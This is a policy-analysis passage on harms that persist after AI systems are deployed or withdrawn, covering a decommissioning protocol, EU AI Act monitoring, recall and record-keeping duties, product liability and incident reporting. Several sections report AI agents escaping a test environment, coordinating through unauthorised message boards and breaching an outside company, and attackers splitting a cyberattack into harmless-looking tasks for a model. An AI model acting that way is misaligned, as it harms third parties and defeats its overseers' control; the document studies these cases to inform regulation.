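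The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to fly without autopilot. A clinic could switch its software off for one day in ten. This would also give it an ongoing measure of unaided skill, which neither colonoscopy study had. But if the Norwegian figures hold elsewhere, inexperienced doctors would find fewer polyps on those days, so preserving doctors' skill would mean worse screening for some patients.

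### Changes of belief

A conversation with a chatbot can also have a lasting effect on what a person believes. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it, while a comparison group discussed something unrelated. The first group's belief in their chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

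The lasting effect here was probably beneficial, since the model used mostly accurate evidence against mostly false claims. The experiment doesn't show that a false belief from a chatbot would last as long, and the follow-up ended after two months. Organisations keep no record of what their chatbots' users came to believe, and Frimpong's categories don't cover such effects well because they were designed for institutions.

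### The decommissioning protocol

For institutions, Frimpong proposes a protocol of thirteen steps, numbered 0 to 12, each with documents an auditor could ask to see. He intends it for high-stakes uses such as recruitment, lending, fraud detection and public services.

Suppose a city has used a system for three years to score housing benefit claims for risk of fraud. Staff investigated 6,000 claims with high scores and stopped 1,500 people's benefits. The city then learns that the system gave high scores to people who work irregular hours, and decides to withdraw it.

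The city first has to preserve the evidence. It sets out what justifies a withdrawal and has someone sign the decision, so that the system can't fall out of use without one (step 0). It archives the scores, logs and data, and a timeline of what staff did about each score (step 1). It also records what the system was meant for and how people actually used it (step 2). It may find, for example, that the debt collection office had been using the scores to decide whom to pursue first. If a supplier holds the logs, the city needs to get them before the contract ends.

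The next steps assess what remains:

- Step 3 reviews incidents and near misses, such as a case in which a caseworker noticed an error just before the city stopped someone's benefit.
- Step 4 traces the system's labels through other records. The city may find that 6,000 files still say "high risk".
- Step 5 compares procedures from before and after the system. Caseworkers may still demand six months of payslips from anyone with irregular hours, although the score that prompted the rule is gone.
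- Step 6 checks whether staff can still do the work. Those who joined in the last three years may never have chosen a case for investigation themselves.
- Step 7 examines complaints, lost trust and which groups the system excluded.

To estimate the harm, the city could review a random sample of 150 of the 1,500 stopped benefits. If 45 of these decisions were wrong, the total number of wrong decisions would probably be between about 340 and 560. The city could use this estimate to decide how large a redress operation it needs, but it would have to review the other cases to find out who else is owed money.

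Some of this work has to start before withdrawal. Step 5 requires the old procedures, and step 6 is convincing only if staff were tested before the system arrived. If the city kept neither the procedures nor the test results, it can describe how people work now but can't tell what the system changed.

The city begins repair by giving people a way to challenge past decisions and obtain compensation (step 8). It then corrects its records and procedures and retrains staff (step 10), tells the public what went wrong (step 11), and applies the lessons to future purchases and audits (step 12). The Dutch experience suggests that the city should write to all 1,500 people instead of waiting for them to apply, and should not turn anyone away on the basis of a quick first check. It should also archive each "high risk" label when it corrects the live file, because the label may be a claimant's best evidence.

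Step 9 is to name an officer responsible for the remaining risk and the repairs. This seems too late, since somebody has to carry out the nine steps before it. The city could appoint that person at step 0 and give them a budget and the authority to change other departments' records. Otherwise it could satisfy the auditor with just a name on a form, the kind of "paper compliance" that Frimpong wants to prevent.

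### Documenting evidence against oneself

A city that completed these steps would produce much of the evidence that could be used against it. Frimpong raises this objection to his own proposal. He argues that organisations avoid assigning blame after a failure because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, yet his protocol asks them to record who was responsible. An organisation that volunteers to do so also takes on a burden that its competitors avoid, so he doesn't expect many to volunteer.

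Frimpong suggests making the protocol a condition of contracts, so that a bank, health system or government agency could refuse to buy from suppliers that don't accept it. This would help the city obtain its supplier's logs, but much of the debris is in the buyer's own records, routines and staff, and a contract with a supplier doesn't force the buyer to examine those. It also doesn't cover an organisation that builds its own system. Frimpong also suggests that regulators require a withdrawal report as part of a licence or an audit, which could fill this gap.

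He adds that honest disclosure needs some legal protection, as in aviation, particularly for preserving evidence, reviewing incidents and assigning responsibility. He expects that without it, only the organisations with the least to hide would adopt the protocol. But the protection would need limits. If it kept the city's archive out of court, the people who had lost their benefits could find it harder to prove their claims. A narrower rule could reduce fines for organisations that disclose problems in good faith, while leaving victims free to use the evidence.

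Frimpong has not tested the protocol on a real withdrawal, and the Dutch and Amazon cases only illustrate the problem it is meant to solve. There is no evidence yet about what it would cost, whether it would find debris that an ordinary audit misses, or whether it would get compensation to people sooner. As a first test, two teams of auditors could separately apply the six questions to the same withdrawn system and compare their answers.

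## Which legal duties continue after release, and for how long?

Frimpong suggests that regulators require a report when an organisation withdraws a high-stakes AI system. The EU's AI Act does not require one, but several of its duties continue after release. Another law, the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text.

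Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and biometric identification. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system that is a safety component of such a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside check before sale. An ordinary chatbot or coding agent is not high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of these purposes.

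### Post-market monitoring

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on the system after its sale or first use. This duty lasts for the system's lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems. Some of the data comes from deployers, who must also monitor the system and inform the provider. Police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data, so the provider of a police system may learn little about how it works in practice.

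Article 72 requires data on a system's "performance", which the Act defines as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If a hiring tool ranks applicants as employers want, but people it repeatedly rejects give up on the profession, the provider could monitor the tool's performance carefully and never find out. The Act's definition of a monitoring system is somewhat broader, since it refers to experience gained from a system's use. A provider could follow up with rejected applicants under that definition, but nothing clearly requires it to. The Act also doesn't define when a system's lifetime ends. The natural reading is that it ends when the last deployer stops using the system, and monitoring would end then too.

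The Omnibus loosened the rules on how providers plan their monitoring. Under the original Article 72(3), the Commission had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. To give providers more flexibility, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have dropped the harmonised plan. In the final version, every provider still needs a plan, but the Commission only has to issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027.

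Flexibility makes some sense because heart monitors and CV screeners have little in common, and makers of regulated products often already have a monitoring plan. But authorities will find it harder to compare plans that don't follow a common list. A binding list could also have required providers to look for delayed effects.

### When Article 72 applies

Secondary sources give different starting dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that the monitoring duty began to apply on 2 August 2026 for AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 for the requirements on Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those on Annex I systems.

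The amended AI Act gives grounds for both an August 2026 start and a later one for the monitoring duty in Article 72. Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies from 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check.

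Article 111(2) is more decisive. If a high-risk system reached the market before the postponed date, only the Act's prohibitions apply to it unless its design changes significantly after that date. A CV screener that goes on sale in March 2027 is therefore exempt from Article 72, and it stays exempt after December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. A court could still prefer the 2026 date, but it is hard to see which provider that date would apply to.

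| Class of system | New systems must comply from | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses (hiring, credit, benefits) | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| Annex I, Section A (medical devices, toys, lifts) | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant design change |
| Annex I, Section B (cars, aircraft, trains, ships, machinery) | Never directly | Never directly |
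| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date for their class above | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems could last for years. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design doesn't change. A provider could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and still sell it in 2035 without monitoring it under Article 72. The rule also gives the provider a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the product safer.

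For the products in Section B, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, states that sector-specific laws will eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. Those articles cover logging and human oversight but not post-market monitoring, so monitoring of self-driving cars will depend on vehicle law.

The Omnibus attributes the compliance burden behind these changes to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. These are real obstacles, since a provider can't easily show that it meets a requirement before anyone has worked out how to measure it. But as a result of the changes, many systems sold in the meantime may never come under Article 72.

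### Correction, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Under Article 79, a national authority that finds that a risky system breaks the Act gives the company at most 15 working days to fix the problem. If the company does too little, the authority can itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 82, an authority can demand measures even against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

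"Withdrawal" here means stopping the supply of a system still on its way to customers. "Recall" means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service, or disabling it. Neither term covers the outputs a system has already produced. If an authority recalled the fraud score used by the imaginary city in Frimpong's protocol, Articles 20 and 79 wouldn't require anyone to remove the "high risk" labels from 6,000 files.

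Data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place, gives people more recourse against such labels. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have inaccurate personal data corrected for as long as an organisation holds it. The organisation must normally pass the correction on to anyone it gave the data to. However, people must first know that the label exists, and a city could argue that a risk score accurately recorded what the system calculated.

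Two narrow provisions of the AI Act cover what a system leaves behind. Article 46 lets police or civil protection authorities start using a high-risk system that hasn't been through its assessment in an emergency and ask for permission afterwards. If permission is refused, they must stop and discard all the results and outputs. Under Article 26, if a judge or authority refuses permission for police to search recorded images for a suspect's face, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. Legislators can evidently write such duties, at least where one organisation holds all the results and somebody makes a clear decision that the use was improper.

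### Renewed assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider defined in advance are not substantial modifications.

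Only a change to the system triggers this duty. The falling credit scores in Liu and colleagues' lending model would not trigger it, because the bank's software stays the same. Post-market monitoring might also miss the falling scores if it tracked only accuracy, for the reason Valdrighi and colleagues give.

Some systems are also checked periodically. When an outside body certifies a system, Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits the certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. But for hiring, credit, public benefits and most other Annex III uses, providers assess their own systems, so they have no certificate that could expire.

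If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 of the Act also requires its provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. This would apply to predictive policing software that learns from arrests its own forecasts led to. It doesn't apply to records that mislead people or other organisations' systems.

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version, replacing the original provider. The original provider must still give the new one information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that others may not turn its system into a high-risk one. This puts the provider's duties on the company that knows about the change, but after several rounds of modification that company may know little about how the underlying model was built.

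### General-purpose models

Most chatbots and agents run on general-purpose models, which have separate rules. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules, in Article 55, apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

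Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, secure the models against attack, and track and report serious incidents. It sets no end date for these duties. It covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, and has no exception for open-weight models.

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, signatories monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback. They must also send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an updated risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code names four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,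 radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, but it is doubtful whether false references or GPT-4o's flattery would qualify.

The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93, but this can't bring back downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

The Act does not apply to research and testing on models before they reach the market. This exemption may cover the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened in training or evaluation. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by accident.

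### How long records and claims last

The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. The table combines its time limits with those of the AI Act.

| Duty or limit | How long | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers keep a high-risk system's logs (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | At least 6 months | Not stated; presumably when the system creates the log |
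| A person brings a liability claim (Directive, Article 16) | 3 years | When the person knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable |
| The AI Office penalises a breach by an operator it supervises (AI Act, Article 75c) | 5 years | On the day of the breach, or when a continuing breach ends |
| The provider keeps technical documentation (AI Act, Article 18) | 10 years | When the system reaches the market or enters service |
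| Liability ends (Directive, Article 17) | 10 years | When the product reaches the market or enters service |
| Liability ends for injuries that were slow to appear (Directive, Article 17) | 25 years | The same |

Providers must keep a system's documentation for ten years from its release, not from its withdrawal. If a city uses a system for the first nine of those years, the provider may destroy the documentation a year after the city stops. The documentation includes the monitoring plan, but Article 18 doesn't list the data collected under that plan among the records providers must keep.

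Many lasting effects appear after the minimum period for keeping logs has ended. Anthropic took about six to eight months to discover its fourth incident. Delays can be a bigger problem for a system that runs for years, such as the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, which was used from 2013 to 2019. If it had flagged a family in June 2013 and the tax authority had kept logs only for the AI Act's minimum period, the authority could have deleted the log by the end of that year.

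The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 could have read the technical documentation, which would probably have shown that the algorithm used nationality as a risk factor. But the inquiry could no longer have found out what score this family received or which facts about them had produced it. Running the family's case through the algorithm again wouldn't have helped, because the algorithm was self-learning and had changed since 2013, and Article 18 doesn't require anyone to keep old versions of a system. From 2023 the authority could have destroyed the documentation too, while the redress operation was still running.

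The Act requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If people can challenge an authority's decisions for years, the authority would struggle to justify keeping logs for only six months. But a benefits system's logs cover every claimant, including the large majority who are never investigated, so data protection law may require earlier deletion, which the Act allows. A sensible compromise might be to keep the logs of each decision against a claimant until the claimant can no longer challenge it, and to delete the rest sooner.

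The Omnibus also lets the AI Office order an operator to retain data that the Office needs to check compliance (Article 75a). This power covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company has built on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. An order cannot preserve data that the operator has already deleted.

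### Product liability

The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant has to show damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has this control if it can supply updates itself or through another company. When judging whether a product was defective, a court can consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after its sale.

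This gives manufacturers a reason to keep repairing products, although the Directive doesn't itself require them to supply updates. The developer of a hosted model normally has control as long as the service runs. The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a corrected version, but it isn't liable merely because a user never installs it.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but an ordinary update does not. This distinction will matter for AI models that change every few weeks, because several small updates could together alter a model's behaviour, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. It is unclear how much combined change courts would treat as a substantial modification.

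The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model as a hobby is exempt. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in it. These rules protect volunteers who couldn't afford insurance, and claimants can still sue the company unless they downloaded the model directly. Courts may have to decide whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers to its other services.

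Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't count on their own. A person whose cancer went untreated because of defective diagnostic software could claim, but Hugging Face couldn't have claimed against OpenAI, and neither could a Dutch parent whose only loss was the benefit.

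The 25-year limit exists for injuries that take a long time to show. But a provider may destroy a system's technical documentation after ten years, so a claim can remain possible for up to 15 years after the AI Act stops requiring anyone to keep the evidence. The Directive partly compensates for this by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The presumption for refusing disclosure applies only to evidence the company still has, so it doesn't help a claimant when the company has lawfully deleted the records.

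### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires developers to monitor AI systems after release, correct them or keep records of them for a set time. Federal duties depend on the type of product. Manufacturers of medical devices, including AI software that counts as a device, must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Carmakers must tell owners about safety defects and repair them for free for 15 years after the first sale. Hiring tools and chatbots have no equivalent federal rules. Some states do require developers to report serious incidents, and the FTC can impose duties on individual companies through settlements like those with Everalbum and Rite Aid.

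Product liability is mainly a matter of state law. States differ on whether software counts as a product and on whether a claim expires a fixed number of years after the sale.

The difference from Europe is smaller in practice than in the text of the law. As of October 2026, Article 72 does not require the provider of a hiring tool to monitor it either, and won't until December 2027 at the earliest. The clearest difference today is that the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply.

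### What the duties reach

In the stock model, a recall lowers *a*, the number of new effects a system causes each month. Few provisions in these laws raise *d*, the share of effects that fades or gets repaired. The GDPR's right to correction raises it for personal records, and the rules on discarding outputs raise it in a few police and emergency cases. Compensation helps the person harmed but usually leaves the effect in place.

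The files, accounts and scheduled tasks that an agent leaves behind mostly fall outside Article 72 of the EU AI Act, because a general-purpose agent isn't high-risk by default. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but it doesn't specifically require anyone to delete what an agent leaves behind. For copied models, legal duties fall on whoever modifies or sells them commercially. This works for companies with an EU address but works poorly for anonymous uploaders.

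The Act covers organisations best while they are using a system. During use, deployers must assign competent people to oversee it, and its design must help those people stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. After withdrawal, no provision requires anyone to check whether staff can still do the work or whether their procedures still assume a score the system no longer produces. The city in Frimpong's protocol could skip most of his thirteen steps without breaking the Act.

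Effects on whole populations get the least attention. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to society as a whole that can spread at scale, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models also invent references, so a provider could reasonably argue that Article 55 doesn't cover false references, even if they seriously damage the scientific record.

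## Can incident reporting catch harms that are gradual or have many causes?

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, a provider learns about its own system. An incident report passes that kind of information to someone else, who may also have reports about other systems and can notice what the reports have in common.

A reporting duty has a trigger (the events that count), a reporter, a deadline, a recipient and follow-up. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack at the bottom of the queue, and the caller dies. Under Article 73 of the Act, the emergency service tells the software's provider. The provider has at most ten days to report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, and must then investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause.

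This works well when a harm has a date, a victim and one product behind it.

### Four reporting duties

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
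| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | DIGIT, an agency that the Act created |

Article 73 has the same timing problem as Article 72, so it binds hardly anyone before December 2027. The RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027.

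Both EU duties depend on a *serious incident*. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies complain they can't build a reporting process around them.

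The word "indirectly" covers harms that result from a long chain of causes. If a hiring tool gives women lower scores and a manager then rejects them, the provider must still report the incident, even though the manager made the decision. Gradual harm is harder to catch because the 15-day deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a provider that never compares rejection rates may never learn that its tool discriminates.

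The American laws use a narrower trigger, the "critical safety incident". California, New York and Illinois (SB 315, also effective in 2027) define it identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of its four categories require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

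California officials said the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for deception could apply. That category applies only if the model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and the event shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

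Arnold and Llerena think it is debatable whether the first condition is met, because the agents may simply have used every available route to solve their task. They wrote in July, before OpenAI described the agents' unauthorised message boards, which strengthen the case for deception. The second condition is easier to meet, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and presumably did not intend an attack on a real company. They think the third is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with little financial damage is far less severe than mass casualties.

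Their main objection is that a company often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or how dangerous the event was, until someone investigates. These laws require a report only once those facts are established, but the report ought to be what starts the investigation. Because New York copied the definition, a similar breach in 2027 would probably fall outside its law too.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying that both companies reported their incidents before making them public. Whether they were required to is less clear. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the breach arguably led to none of the four results in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious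 incidents, but they aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Act's exemption for research and testing adds to the doubt. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman says the law applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU market. But four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, say it doesn't cover testing at all.

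OpenAI's notification led to some follow-up. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked for more information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models. As of October 2026, it had not found that either company broke the law. California had no comparable report to follow up, and Arnold and Llerena say that even a mandatory report there would need little more than a date and a short summary.

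### One system, one event

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, some harms have no identifiable culprit. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) address these harms in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. In January 2026 they criticised the draft guidance on Article 73 that the European Commission had published for comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). They say the draft assumes that each incident is a single event caused by one system.

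Fernández Ashman and colleagues' main example is the German fuel market, where prices rose without any agreement to raise them after petrol stations' pricing algorithms began to react to one another. If two stations in a small town use software that matches each other's price cuts within minutes, a station that cuts its price gains no customers and earns less on every litre. Both programs learn to stop cutting. Each software provider would see its product working as intended and earning its client more, so it would have nothing to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues say that large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium have seen similar effects.

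They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. An example from 2025 involves one AI system but many events. State-linked attackers split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and had Claude carry them out one at a time. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident.

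Better guidance could close only part of the gap these examples show. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to become legally binding in August 2026, but Commission guidelines can only interpret a law, not extend it, and Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Annex III doesn't list software that prices petrol or trades shares, so its providers would have no duty to report even under perfect guidance. Higher fuel prices also may not count as "serious harm to property". The 2025 attack falls under Article 55 instead, because Claude is a general-purpose model.

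Guidance could help where high-risk systems affect each other, as when two companies' software controls parts of the same power grid. It could tell each provider to report an outage that its system contributed to, even if the other system contributed more. The authority could then put the two reports together.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also complained that the draft offered no route for reports from users, researchers or whistleblowers. The Commission has since opened confidential channels for employees of AI companies and for users, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports. These channels are for reporting illegal conduct, so they don't obviously suit someone who has suffered a small harm when no rule may have been broken.

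### Finding a pattern in many small reports

Someone refused a bank loan can't tell whether the refusal was a fluke or part of a pattern. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a public database for each system, where people report bad experiences. After every new report, a statistical test checks whether any group is overrepresented in the reports.

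The test compares two shares. Let μ⁰ be a group's share of everyone who uses the system or is subject to it, and μ its share of the reports. The administrator chooses a factor β, and the test raises an alarm for the group once there is strong evidence that

μ > β × μ⁰

If a group makes up 10% of applicants and β is 2, the test checks for evidence that the group files more than 20% of the reports.

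Checking after every report creates a problem, because someone who looks often enough will eventually see a chance cluster. The version of the test that did best overall handles this as a bet. For the 10% group, start with a pot of 1. Multiply it by 1.8 whenever a report comes from the group and by 0.8 whenever one comes from anybody else. If the group files exactly 20% of the reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the pot has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, each with its own pot, the chance of any false alarm is then at most 10%, however long the test runs. If the group really files 40% of the reports, its pot will typically pass 290 after about 56 of them. (The actual method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.)

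Dai and colleagues tried this on reports to VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. They took the reports that mentioned myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after a COVID-19 vaccination, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. However, Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas in 2021 somebody would first have had to suspect it, perhaps from the case studies that doctors were publishing.

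Their other dataset consists of American mortgage applications made to three large lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. No one had collected complaints, so they simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 runs with 115 groups. A risk of 1 is the average for all applicants.

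| Who reports | Reports needed (β = 1.2) | True risk of the flagged group | Reports needed (β = 1.6) | True risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with sound finances | 638 | 1.70 | 4,157 | 1.82 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 2,714 | 1.75 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 1,688 | 1.71 |

The test correctly identified groups that had been refused more often. But it flagged groups soonest when most of the reports came from people with poor finances, whom the lenders may have had good reason to refuse. A quicker, less careful version did worse under those conditions. With β at 1.6, it stopped after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had an average risk of 1.05, barely above normal.

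Differences in who chooses to report can distort the result in either direction. If a group files b times as many reports per actual harm as the population does, an alarm shows only that the group's risk is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, that is at least 1.4 times the average. In the simulation where mostly people with poor finances reported, b reached 2.7 for one group. With the same β, an alarm would then show only that the group's risk was at least 0.65 times the average, so the group might be safer than average.

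Underreporting is worse than a false alarm, because it produces no alarm that anyone could check. If members of a group are harmed twice as often as other people but are half as likely to report each harm, the group's share of the reports equals its share of the population and the test finds nothing. People who don't know that software made the decision, or who fear the authority that uses it, will probably report less. The Dutch parents accused of fraud could well have been such a group.

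The method also relies on differences in harm between groups, so it would miss a chatbot that gives all its users slightly worse advice. The administrator has to know who is subject to the system, and the company may be the only one with that data. For these reasons, an alarm is best treated as the start of an investigation, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes it.

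Incident reporting may be able to catch harm from several systems, though this is difficult. The administrator can use any group that is identifiable from the reports, so a form could ask which other systems were involved. People assessed by both a tenant-screening tool and a credit score could then be one group, provided that somebody knows how many such people there are.

### The case for near misses

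A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and discusses near misses as one of the main design choices. The usual argument for reporting them is that they are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Papernotes' summary of the review gives hospital figures in which 82% of safety events caused no injury, 18% a minor one and fewer than 1% a serious one. It also gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event, which fits the hospital figures only if "harmful" means seriously harmful.

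*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet from their test environment by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed. The attack on Hugging Face came more than six weeks later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A duty to report near misses would have required someone to report the May escape in writing to an outsider. That might have helped, but the value of such a report depends on whether its reader sees why it matters, and OpenAI's own on-call staff let the June evaluation continue.

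Wei and Heim also favour collecting reports from many kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Reports from many kinds of people matter for harms with many causes, because each person involved may know of only one cause.

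A reporting system can aim to learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both, since people who expect a fine will not volunteer their errors. They suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for employees, as in aviation, and another where public complaints can lead to an audit.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, addresses its brief to lawmakers in the EU and the American states. It recommends that they:

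1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and a company's internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of serious enough incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, meaning ways to establish which agent, and which operator, caused an effect.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the legal consequences.
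7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable without any argument about deception. The third responds to how outsiders investigated it. OpenAI chose the investigators and limited them to one week in July, and GovAI says that such limits left important questions open. EU law doesn't require an independent investigation. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". An investigator with a legal right to the records would not depend on the company's choices.

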